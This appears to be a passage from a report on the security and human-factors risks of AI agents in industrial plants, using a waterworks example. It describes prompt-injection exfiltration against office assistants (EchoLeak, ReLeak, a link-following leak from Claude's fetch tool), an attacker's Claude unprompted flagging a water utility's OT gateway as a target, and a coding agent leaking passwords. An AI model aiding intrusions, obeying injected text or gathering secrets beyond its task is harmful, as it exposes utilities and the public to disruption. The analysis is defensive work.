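Dragos (2026) reports that several groups went further in 2025. It says that from March to July, a group it calls KAMACITE systematically scanned the components of entire control loops in US infrastructure. A control loop is the full circuit that keeps a process on target, such as the waterworks' analyser, PLC and dosing pump, plus the screen operators use to supervise them. VOLTZITE took configuration files and alarm data from engineers' computers and investigated which conditions would shut down a process. A third group, AZURITE, took network diagrams, alarm data and process information. Dragos' shorter summary, *Launched*, describes this material as "only useful for disrupting operations".

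A competitor might also want a factory's process data, but alarm data is unusually useful to an attacker. Alarm limits show how far a value can drift before the system alerts anyone, and the history of past shutdowns shows which conditions cause them.

The claim about VOLTZITE is more worrying than the one about KAMACITE, because files from an engineer's computer show much more about a process than a list of exposed devices does. KAMACITE scanned internet-exposed operator screens, motor drives, meters and communication gateways, and Dragos infers from this selection that the group was mapping loops. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* notes that Dragos found no evidence of successful break-ins during the scanning.

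Dragos sells OT monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that attackers are studying plants. Its chief executive, Robert Lee, co-wrote both the kill chain paper and the E-ISAC study. When Dragos announces that VOLTZITE has reached Stage 2, it is rating its own observations on a scale that Lee helped devise. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and few others can see inside so many plants, but the theory and much of the evidence come from a small group of people.

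Government confirmation is only partial. The agencies' 2024 statement supports the view that Volt Typhoon wants to disrupt OT, but it predates the thefts that Dragos describes. No agency appears to have publicly confirmed the mapping of US control loops in 2025. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with other agencies, reports that other attackers, linked to Iran, interfered with the engineering files that hold controllers' programs and with the data on operators' screens, which disrupted operations and cost the victims money. In July, the FBI and its partners added advice on detecting malicious changes inside controller programs.

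The best official record of an attack that followed long observation comes from Poland. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large combined heat and power plant. The Hacker News (2026), citing Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, reports that they had been stealing data from the heat and power plant since March. The stolen data helped them gain higher privileges and move through the plant's network. They then tried to run data-wiping software, but it failed and the heating stayed on.

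In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heat and power plant and described the campaign's aim as purely destructive. At that plant too, the attackers explored the network before disrupting it. At the first plant, about nine months of access and theft did not produce the effect the attackers wanted, which shows the limits of observation.

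### The Monterrey water utility

In all these cases, people had to recognise which systems and documents mattered. In January 2026, an AI model did some of that work for an intruder at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. The unidentified attacker used two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, in a campaign that also hit several Mexican government organisations. The security company Gambit found traces of the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the part involving the utility.

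According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had already broken into the utility's office network and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between plant equipment and office systems. Claude identified the gateway as a route towards the plant and rated it an important target. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* adds that the attacker had not asked Claude to look for OT. Every attempt to get into the gateway failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had gained a view of the plant's operations.

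On the web page promoting its report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, Dragos writes that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of OT and that "The AI provided it." In the report itself, however, Dragos concludes that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" but make OT more visible to attackers already in an office network.

The second description fits the evidence better. An OT engineer would have recognised the gateway at once, and an attacker without that background could have looked up the product's name. With the model's help, the attacker didn't have to realise that the gateway was worth looking up. That still matters because, as Dragos points out, far more attackers know office computing than know OT. WaterISAC, the US water sector's body for sharing threat information, also expects more attackers to become capable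 of targeting OT in its report *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*. The report draws on Dragos's findings, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

In the Monterrey case, the attacker ran the model and gave it tools for exploring and attacking the network. The utility had not installed it, and no read-only limit applied to it, so this is not a case of a read-only agent causing harm. It is still relevant because it shows that a general-purpose model could pick out an industrial system from a mass of office data without any briefing on OT. It does not show whether a model can work out how to make a water plant fail, because this one never read the process data.

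### What a plant's own agent adds

None of these attackers is known to have used the plant's own agent, so what follows is inference. An intruder with enough time could find the alarm limits, drawings and maintenance notes without the agent, but the agent changes how much work that takes.

At the waterworks, an intruder would have to search four places for the chlorine target, the alarm limit, the readings of a normal night and the note about the fouled analyser, and realise that they are related. During the alarm at 3:10, the agent combined several of these facts in a short message to the operator. An intruder who read that message would learn that staff have recently seen false low readings and may not believe the next one.

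The agent may also write down facts that no document contained before. A shift summary might record that the standby pump is out of service until Friday, or that the night operator is covering two sites. Experienced staff keep such facts in their heads, where an attacker cannot copy them. These facts are valuable to an attacker because they describe the plant's current condition, while a stolen drawing may be years old.

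Some agents can also explain how a plant works, as GE Vernova's assistant does when an engineer asks what can trip a turbine. Dragos says VOLTZITE was using stolen files to investigate much the same question in 2025. An intruder who reached the assistant's server inside the plant could get an answer in minutes that might otherwise take a control engineer days to work out.

The agent's ability to explain engineering data is the easiest part of its contribution for an attacker to replace. The Monterrey attacker brought commercial models, and anyone who steals a controller's program can ask a model outside the plant to explain it. As models get better at reading engineering data, attackers need the plant's own agent less to understand stolen files. The local facts the agent has collected are harder to replace, because collecting them requires access to the plant's systems.

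That collection usually has to be stored, perhaps in a search index, the agent's memory or a log of past conversations. After the Ukrainian attack, E-ISAC advised companies to find out where information useful to an attacker was kept, hold it in as few places as possible and control who could reach it. An agent's store adds another place and makes access control harder, because an employee who isn't allowed to open the network diagrams might still get their contents by asking the agent. A thief could copy the whole store, and an intruder with a stolen password could question the agent.

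Questioning the agent has some disadvantages for an attacker. If the plant logs questions to the agent, an intruder's questions may be easier to spot than file openings, which number in the thousands. A night operator, for example, has little reason to ask which faults would stop chlorination without raising an alarm. The agent can also give wrong answers. An operator who gets a bad explanation can go and look at the pump, but a distant attacker may base an attack on that explanation and discover the error only when the attack fails. The kill chain includes a testing phase partly for this reason. Someone who stole a log of questions and answers would avoid both disadvantages, because they could read it without asking the agent anything and compare the answers with one another.

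### Whether knowledge matters without access

One objection is that someone who knows everything about the waterworks but cannot reach its controls can do nothing to the water. On this view, a stolen manual poses little danger to a plant that keeps intruders out of its control network. The record partly supports this. The pipeline intruders made no known attempt to change operations, and when Assante and Lee wrote, researchers had found no attack that followed from Havex.

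Knowledge of a plant multiplies the risk created by access to its controls, so it matters most at plants whose controls are already easy to reach. As a made-up example, suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of reaching the waterworks' controls and, once there, a 10% chance of knowing enough to cause the harm they want. The yearly risk of that harm is 0.2%. If notes stolen from the agent raise the 10% to 50%, the risk rises to 1%. If nobody can reach the controls, the risk is zero however much they know.

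In practice, some knowledge also helps an attacker gain access. The pipeline intruders took passwords and system manuals in the same searches. An agent that has read the maintenance notes may know which contractor connects remotely and on which days. Assante and Lee point out that attackers can skip Stage 1 if they have already obtained information about the process from a third party. A company that hosts the agent's model or stores its data could be such a third party.

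What an attacker learns about a plant can also stay useful after the attacker loses access. A utility can change its passwords in a day. It can also alter its network so that what intruders learned about it no longer helps them, as Littleton did, according to Dragos. But no utility can afford to move its pipes, replace its pumps and redesign its treatment process after every theft. If the US agencies are right that Volt Typhoon is preparing for a future crisis, it is only weakly reassuring that a stolen procedure has gone unused for several years.

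Attackers can also do harm without any of this knowledge. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint advisory *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* describes groups that look for poorly protected control devices on the internet and interfere with whatever they find. Some of these attacks have caused physical damage. An agent's notes would add little to such an attack, and operators of a plant with exposed controls should secure them before worrying about its agent. The kill chain can therefore show only that attackers need process knowledge to choose an effect and produce it reliably, since they can break something by luck without it.

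Dragos's view of AI is another reason not to be alarmed. The company has not seen attackers use models to do anything new to industrial equipment, and it rejects the idea that autonomous AI is already attacking plants. This view is based on observed attacks, with Monterrey as the main example, and on the models attackers were using at the start of 2026. It does not cover what a model could do with a plant's alarm history and control logic. The Monterrey attacker never obtained these, but a plant's own agent may have access to them by design.

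A plant can reduce both factors, access and knowledge. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised that "monitoring only" connections should rely on one-way gateways, not on "read only" settings in software. The plant can also limit what the agent collects. An agent that writes shift summaries needs the alarm list and recent readings, but not network diagrams or the trip settings of the SIS. The waterworks could leave those out of the agent's index and delete old conversations after a few weeks. However, if the chlorine supply valve then shuts one night and the operator asks why, the agent may not be able to answer.

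## How plant data leaves through an AI agent that can only read

Leaving network diagrams out of the agent's index limits what an intruder could steal from it. But even without a break-in, the agent sends some plant data outside the waterworks each time it answers a question.

### From the alarm to the model's host

When the chlorine alarm sounds at 3:10, the agent gathers the text of the alarm, the last day of chlorine readings, the state of the dosing pump and Tuesday's note about the fouled analyser. It combines these with its maker's instructions in one long message, called the prompt, and sends it over the internet to the company that hosts the model. Encryption protects the prompt from anyone tapping the line, but the host has to decrypt it before the model can process it.

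The agent usually sends the model several prompts to explain one alarm. After the first, the model may request readings from a second analyser, and then the pump's repair history. Each new prompt normally repeats the earlier material, because the model retains nothing between calls. One reading a minute comes to 1,440 a day per sensor, so a prompt with a day of readings from 40 sensors contains almost 58,000 numbers. The operator sees only four lines of explanation, which don't show how much data left the building.

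The host may then log the prompt and the answer to trace faults or detect misuse. If a different company built the agent, that company may keep its own log. The agent may also save a note in its memory, for example that the outlet analyser tends to read low after heavy rain, and include the note in prompts months later. Attackers can also target stored memory. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described a chain of flaws, since fixed, that attackers could have used to tamper with an AI office assistant's memory and extract sensitive data.

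Some hosts also train later models on customers' prompts unless the contract forbids it. Training slightly changes billions of numbers inside the model, and afterwards nobody can isolate and delete the changes that came from the waterworks' prompts. Most of the detail is lost, but models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, especially ones that appeared many times.

CISA and its partners advise owners to find out where their data is stored, who can view or change it, and whether the vendor uses it from abroad. A data host based in another country may have to obey that country's government, even when its orders conflict with the owner's interests.

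### Why fetching a web page sends data out

If the agent can also search the web, for example to look up a manufacturer's advice on a fouled analyser, it has to send a web server the address of each page it fetches. The server's owner can keep that address, along with the time of the request and the network it came from.

When someone searches the web, the search terms usually form part of the web address. If the agent searches for the analyser's make and model and "low reading after fouling", the search company learns which analyser the waterworks has and what is wrong with it. The request changes nothing on the website, so most people would call it reading. The address of a picture or link in the agent's answer can also carry data. Many chat windows load pictures automatically, which sends the data, and a link sends it if the operator clicks it.

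Controlling who writes the addresses helps only partly. Anthropic restricted the tool that its assistant Claude uses to read web pages, so that Claude could not make up an address containing a user's secrets. The tool opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had used the permission to follow links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. The owner of the site Claude visited had supplied every address, and Claude revealed the information through its choice of which ones to open. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

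### Willison's three conditions

Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes three conditions that an attacker needs to steal data through an AI assistant in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The assistant must be able to read private data, take in text that an attacker could have written, and communicate with the outside world. The attacker uses the text to give the assistant instructions and the outside communication to receive the stolen data.

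The waterworks agent meets the first condition through the historian and the second through contractors' free-text notes. If the utility turns on web search, the agent also meets the third, even though it has no permission to write anything. The connection to the model's host doesn't normally meet the third condition, because an attacker usually can't read what arrives there.

Willison recommends removing one of the three conditions instead of trying to filter out malicious text. Some vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in security because attackers can keep trying. If a filter had an independent 95% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

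Newer models resist these attacks much better. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to inject instructions into Anthropic's coding agent, and all failed against three recent Claude models. Willison would like more independent confirmation and suggests that a malicious software package might still get through. The attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, all about writing software. The result weakens the case for treating every agent as easy to hijack, but a plant that relies on it depends on the model itself to protect its data, and the result may not hold after an update.

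Willison's conditions apply to theft, but data can also leak without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a file it needed during a routine review, so it collected all of the computer's settings, including live passwords. The account draws on data from a company that sells monitoring for AI tools, but an agent could easily make this mistake. At the waterworks, an agent that needs one alarm limit might send the host the whole file of limits.

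### EchoLeak and ReLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions from a company's emails, chats and files. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that could have let an outsider steal data by sending an email, even if the recipient did nothing. Copilot met all three of Willison's conditions because it could search internal material, it read mail from strangers, and its answers could contain links that carried data out.

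Cybersecurity Dive reports that the flaw could have exposed everything Copilot could reach, including chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations. Aim's co-founder said that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence of attacks on any customer. Aim had told Microsoft about the flaw in January, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025). SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

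Eighteen months later, researchers at Cato AI Labs described three more flaws in the same product, under the name ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that a single email could again have exposed work emails, chats and files. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers know of no real attacks. According to Microsoft's documentation, the isolated environment where Copilot runs code blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed.

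In August 2026, Atlassian fixed a similar flaw in its AI assistant Rovo that could have leaked company data through one crafted link (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*).

Researchers found all these flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them, and none involved a plant. An attacker would have more trouble getting text to the waterworks' agent than to an office assistant, because only staff and contractors can write in the maintenance notes, while anyone can email an office worker. The waterworks loses that protection if the utility lets the agent read email or web pages. A plant may also wait longer for a fix. Microsoft could repair Copilot for every customer at once, but Willison points out that vendors cannot protect people who combine tools from different sources themselves. The same applies to a utility that has a contractor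 assemble its agent.

### What a one-way gateway does for secrecy

A one-way gateway at the waterworks would not stop this kind of leak, because it is designed to let data out and doesn't control who reads the chlorine readings afterwards. Governments sometimes install the same hardware in the opposite direction, so that data can enter a secret network but not leave it. If a plant did this to protect its secrets, it would open its control network to incoming traffic.

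Installing a gateway can increase the amount of data at risk. The plant has to select the data in advance, so engineers who don't know which of several hundred sensors will matter during the next alarm have a good reason to send data from all of them. CISA and its partners warn that centralising operational data creates a risk, because attackers can use it to plan more targeted damage.

Their advice on pushing data out therefore covers what the plant sends as well as the direction it travels. They prefer designs that move only "required features or summaries" out of the plant. They recommend one-way transfer through a staging area with an audit trail for data that has to reach the business network. Any protection for secrets in this design comes from choosing what to send and checking what was sent.

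### What documents and measurements reveal

In the joint guidance, the agencies ask owners to prioritize two kinds of plant data. The first is engineering data, in which they include operating sequences, safety information, diagrams and asset lists. They say this data has "enduring value" and is highly valuable to attackers. The waterworks' asset list would give the make of every PLC, and its logic diagrams would show which conditions stop the dosing pump. Both stay accurate until somebody rebuilds that part of the plant, which may not happen for decades.

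The second kind is short-lived measurements, such as voltages, temperatures, pressures and flow rates. A single reading is soon out of date, but a series can reveal what an organisation is doing. The flow in a town's water mains would show when its largest factory shuts down for a holiday. In a chemical plant, the temperatures, pressures and feed rates over one batch can amount to the recipe, which a competitor could copy without seeing any drawings. A chemical company may therefore worry more about its measurements than its diagrams, while a water utility, which has few trade secrets, has more reason to protect its diagrams.

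An AI agent can make short-lived data last. The agencies point out that a model trained on measurements may store them "(statistically)" for longer. A log stores the exact values. The historian already keeps the waterworks' readings for years, but inside the plant and mostly as bare numbers. The host's log would contain the same readings along with the equipment name, the time, the contractor's note and a plain-language explanation of what the readings probably meant.

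### Plant documents that have already leaked

No public case appears to involve a plant's own AI agent leaking OT documents. Older thefts show how such documents get out by other routes and what happens to them afterwards.

*Power grid is vulnerable to foreign hacks*, an Associated Press story (Burke and Fahey, 2015), reported that hackers had taken engineering drawings of dozens of power plants. The longer version, published by CBS News as *U.S. power grid vulnerable to foreign hacks, probe finds*, identifies the owner as Calpine, which had 82 plants in the United States and Canada. The hackers took 71 detailed drawings of networks and power stations, which showed exactly where the devices that communicate with turbines and boilers were. They also took passwords for connecting to Calpine's networks. The breach began in August 2013 or earlier, and Calpine learned of it only when the security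 company Cylance found the stolen files. The files were on seven servers that required no password, so other people could have copied them too.

Calpine said that the files came from a contractor, that some of the diagrams dated from 2002 and that they posed no threat, but some outside experts disagreed. Calpine's argument is reasonable for the passwords, which a company can change, though experts told the reporters that skilled hackers could have found a way to update them. It is weaker for the drawings, because Calpine would not say whether the plants' networks still had the same configuration as at the time of the theft. Calpine also depended on a contractor's security to protect the files, much as the waterworks depends on the security of its model's host.

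Mandiant, another security company, tried to measure how often such documents leak. Ransomware gangs often copy a victim's files before locking them, then publish the copies if the victim doesn't pay. According to Industrial Cyber's *Mandiant reveals that multifaceted extortion leaks represent a risk*, Mandiant found more than 3,000 such leaks from 2021, about 1,300 of them from industries likely to use OT. Its analysts examined about 70 by hand and found useful OT information in one in seven, including network diagrams, pictures of operators' panels and details of outside service companies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that one leak contained a hydroelectric producer's list of user privileges and passwords.

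In 2022, Mandiant reported finding OT documents in ten of 70 leaks. News reports generalized this to all industrial leaks, which the method doesn't support. The analysts chose leaks partly because the file lists or the attackers' comments looked interesting, which probably raised the share. They also searched each leak only superficially, which probably lowered it. Even if the sample had been random, ten out of 70 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 8% to 24%. The count shows that OT documents regularly turn up in these leaks, but it doesn't establish how often.

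Nobody appears to have published a newer figure for that share, though there are newer counts of ransomware attacks. Dragos identified 1,020 incidents at industrial organisations in the first quarter of 2026, using public data on victims and the gangs' own posts, but this count doesn't show how many of the stolen files concerned OT. Engineering firms were among the most affected, and they often hold drawings of other companies' plants. In January 2026, a seller on a dark web forum offered 892 files about three large US electricity companies for 6.5 bitcoin, just under $600,000, according to ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach*. The seller claimed to have taken them from the engineering firm Pickett and Associates. TechRadar's *Hackers claim breach of engineering firm* reports that Pickett declined to comment, so the theft is unconfirmed.

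### What each countermeasure stops, and its cost

Sending less data is the most general protection, because nobody can steal from the host what the plant never sent. The waterworks could send hourly averages instead of every reading, and replace equipment names with codes. But a summary can leave out what the agent needs. If chlorine stands at 0.8 milligrams per litre for fifty minutes and at 0.4 for ten, the hourly average is 0.73, above the alarm limit of 0.5. An agent that saw only averages would miss the two earlier dips that week. Engineers can add each hour's lowest value to the summary, but they have to foresee that someone will need it. With codes in place of names, the agent also can't match a fault to the manufacturer's manual.

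Hosting the model inside the plant, as GE Vernova does, avoids relying on an outside host that keeps logs and might be under a foreign government's power. CISA and its partners suggest asking vendors whether their products can run on the owner's premises or without constant internet access. An agent with a local model can still send data out through other channels, such as a web search tool. The waterworks would also have to buy a powerful computer, find someone to maintain it and probably accept a smaller model that makes more mistakes.

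Blocking outbound destinations removes the third of Willison's conditions, the one he considers easiest to remove without making an assistant much less useful. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing web requests and that it began to offer widely in June 2026. Malicious text can still reach the assistant and make an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the setting makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful and is meant for people at higher risk.

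Restricting an agent to approved destinations does not keep data safe if an attacker can read what arrives at one of them. Willison describes two such cases. Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork could send data to Anthropic's own service, where attackers can have accounts too. Salesforce's list for its assistant still contained an expired web domain, which researchers registered. A plant therefore has to check who can read data sent to each approved address. The night-shift agent at the waterworks needs to reach only the model's host, and software outside the agent can ensure it uses the utility's account there. With only that connection, the agent could not look up a manufacturer's latest bulletin, but staff could keep copies of the important manuals inside the plant. The screen that displays the agent's answers needs the same restriction, or it may still load pictures from elsewhere.

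Logging helps a plant find out what data has left, usually after the fact. CISA and its partners recommend recording the data that each system and account sends out, with the AI identified separately from staff and other machines. They also recommend data loss prevention software, which searches prompts and outputs for sensitive material and can block it. Such software recognises a password or a document marked confidential more easily than a paraphrase of how the chlorine alarm works. If the utility sets it to block every equipment name, it will also block most useful questions. A thief could also copy the log, so the utility has to restrict access to it and decide how many months of it to keep for investigators.

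A contract can forbid the host to train on the plant's data and limit how long it keeps prompts. The agencies advise owners to specify where the data may be kept, which paths it takes and how the vendor encrypts and stores it. If the host deletes prompts after one day instead of thirty, a thief who copies its logs gets one night's alarms from the waterworks instead of a month's. The limit doesn't stop an attacker who uses the agent to send data out within seconds, and the utility can rarely check that the host has deleted anything. Short retention also makes faults harder to trace. If the agent gave bad advice three weeks ago, the host will have deleted the prompts that could help explain why, and the utility has to rely on its own log.

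## How far people follow automated recommendations

Hosting the model inside the plant, or limiting what it sends out, protects data but doesn't change what the operator does with the agent's advice. When the agent misjudges the 3:10 chlorine alarm, the mistake harms the town's water only if the operator accepts it. Psychologists have studied this kind of acceptance since the early 1990s, mostly in pilots, doctors and students. Measured rates range from a few per cent to nearly 100%, and part of that variation seems to depend on whether people were doing their own job or a task that meant nothing to them.

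### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias, or relying on automation without checking other evidence, leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice, as the waterworks operator does by sending a technician to clean a working analyser. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. If the agent's shift summary leaves out a failing standby pump, an operator who used to look through the pump readings may read only the summary and miss the fault.

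Complacency is the habit of checking automation too little. An operator who never checks the summaries is complacent even in a month when every summary is correct. The habit does no harm until the automation fails, so a plant cannot detect it from incident records.

Researchers have proposed several causes, the simplest of which is saved effort. To check the agent's explanation, the operator has to open the trend, compare it with a second analyser and perhaps take a sample, while accepting the explanation takes no work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

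Past success is another cause, because each correct explanation makes the next check seem less worthwhile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Making an agent more accurate may therefore make operators less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. If an agent is wrong about one alarm in 20, an operator who handles ten alarms a shift sees a mistake every second shift on average and learns to expect them. If it is wrong about one in 1,000, the operator may work a hundred shifts without seeing a mistake, and will probably have stopped checking by the time one comes.

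*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research links automation bias to people doing several things at once, although the bias has also appeared in people with a single task.

The last proposed cause is diffused responsibility. People often work less hard in a group because they expect others to do their share, and they may treat a computer as another member of the group. If so, adding a second person might not help. In a simulated flight experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation missed and to follow its wrong instructions.

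### The early aviation experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding experiment. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, keeping a marker on target while watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that watched the gauges, announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

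The aid failed to announce a few events. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, while students without it responded to 97%. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. They could have avoided both kinds of error by checking the gauges. However, they had only brief training and faced no consequences if they crashed.

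*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) reports higher rates from the same group of researchers, 55% for omission errors and nearly 100% for commission errors. Those figures appear to come from a smaller 1998 simulator study, for which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues recruited professional airline pilots. Despite their experience, almost all the pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed it running normally.

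Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how a suggestion affects the search for a plan by giving 30 airline pilots a computer tool for rerouting a flight around bad weather. In one version, pilots could only sketch their own routes. In another, they could also set limits, such as on turbulence, and ask the computer for a route that met them. The most automated version proposed a route as soon as the problem appeared. In some scenarios this route was poor because the computer's weather model left something out. Pilots who saw it early explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to choose a poor plan.

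The pilots in that experiment reasoned aloud throughout, but the computer's route changed which facts they considered. Similarly, even a conscientious operator at the waterworks who reads that the analyser is probably fouled may examine the analyser's history carefully and never look at the dosing pump's supply.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on the effects of automating more of a task. People with more automation performed better and had less work while it functioned. When it failed, they performed worse and understood the situation less well than people with less automation. These losses were most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

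A read-only agent can present information and leave the decision to the operator, or it can choose an action itself. The waterworks agent could show the operator the two earlier dips and Tuesday's maintenance note without drawing a conclusion. By adding that dosing needs no change, it chooses an action, even though it has no permission to carry one out. The plant's access controls treat both messages the same.

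### Experiments in simulated control rooms

Few experiments have tested AI advice on control-room tasks. The most detailed come from a European research group that built a simulator of a formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with 48 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. An AI system identified faults and recommended steps for 25 of them, while the other 23 had only on-screen procedures. The AI combined a model of the plant's physics and its uncertainties with software that had learned by trial and error to suggest exact settings.

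The volunteers dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a tank failed, and in the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply. The group with the AI reacted and recovered significantly faster in both. There was no clear difference between the groups in the third, which threatened to overheat the reactor. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but the overall workload score did not differ between the groups. The clearer effect was lower frustration in the group with the AI.

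The group with the AI did worse on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the process is doing and will do next. The researchers measured this by questioning the volunteers during each fault. The groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about their own awareness, which they filled in afterwards. If the first result is right, the volunteers with the AI understood less without noticing it.

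Some of the gap between the groups with and without the AI may come from the questions they were asked. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists the questions used on the same simulator. People without the AI had to say which alarm needed checking first and why, while people with it had to say what the AI's advice was about.

Amazu and colleagues describe a larger test, with 92 volunteers in four groups, each with a different combination of alarm display and procedures. The volunteers were 25 years old on average and trained for 30 to 45 minutes. The group using paper procedures and colour-coded alarms, without AI, rated its procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups did. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports on 47 people using the same simulator. The three samples seem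 to overlap, so they are better treated as one body of evidence than as 187 separate people.

These tests compared people's performance with and without AI help. They were not designed to show how people respond when the AI is confidently wrong, so they give no rate of automation bias. The same is true of an older test in which 32 graduate students acted as nuclear operators. With a computer system helping them choose the right procedure for an abnormal event, they decided faster, made fewer errors and reported less mental effort. The researchers did not measure situation awareness.

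Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) included wrong advice in a simulated process-control task with 24 participants. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could open the information needed to verify each diagnosis, but they generally opened too little of it, and those who eventually followed a wrong diagnosis had been checking the least. The aid was a simple program that, unlike a language model, could not answer questions or generate arguments for its diagnoses.

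Power grid researchers have tested more experienced people. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment at a US national laboratory, in a replica control room with 16 operator consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. The researchers looked for participants with substantial expertise in running a grid. Because of COVID restrictions, they tested each person alone with the AI, although real operators work in teams.

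Most of the other participants were students, who are cheaper and easier to recruit in large numbers. Results from students can be useful if someone later checks them on operators. The NRC did this in its research on nuclear control-room tasks, which did not concern AI advice. It ran three large experiments with novices and then a fourth with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. Researchers studying AI advice have mostly not yet checked their results on operators. No published experiment appears to have measured how often working plant operators accept wrong advice from a language model.

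### Evidence from medicine and the military

Medicine has better evidence about professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, collects much of it. In the best-known experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

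| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The drop in scores is measured against mammograms that came with a correct suggestion, which probably raised the scores in the middle column, so the drop is probably larger than it would be against radiologists working unaided. The study also differed from clinical practice, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

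That experiment tested commission errors. A smaller one tested omission errors in ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service, who had years of experience with such images. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An agent that does not flag a faulty pump could similarly make an operator more likely to miss the fault.

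Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect among 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then again with AI advice at least two weeks later. They were more accurate overall with the AI, but wrong advice led them to abandon correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%.

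The 7% figure is much lower than the radiologists' error rates partly because it includes only correct judgements that the AI overturned, while the radiologists' rates include every wrong answer given after bad advice, whatever its cause. Anyone who quotes one of these figures as the rate of automation bias needs to say which measure it uses.

For estimates on a scale, researchers can also measure how far a person moves towards the advice. The weight of advice is

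(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the operator first thinks there is a 60% chance that the dosing pump has failed, the agent puts it at 20%, and the operator settles on 40%. The weight given to the agent's advice is (40 − 60) ÷ (20 − 60), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 for advice in general, and about 0.54 in a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's first judgement. Under time pressure, it counted for more, and wrong advice led the experts further from the right answer, though it did not mislead them more often.

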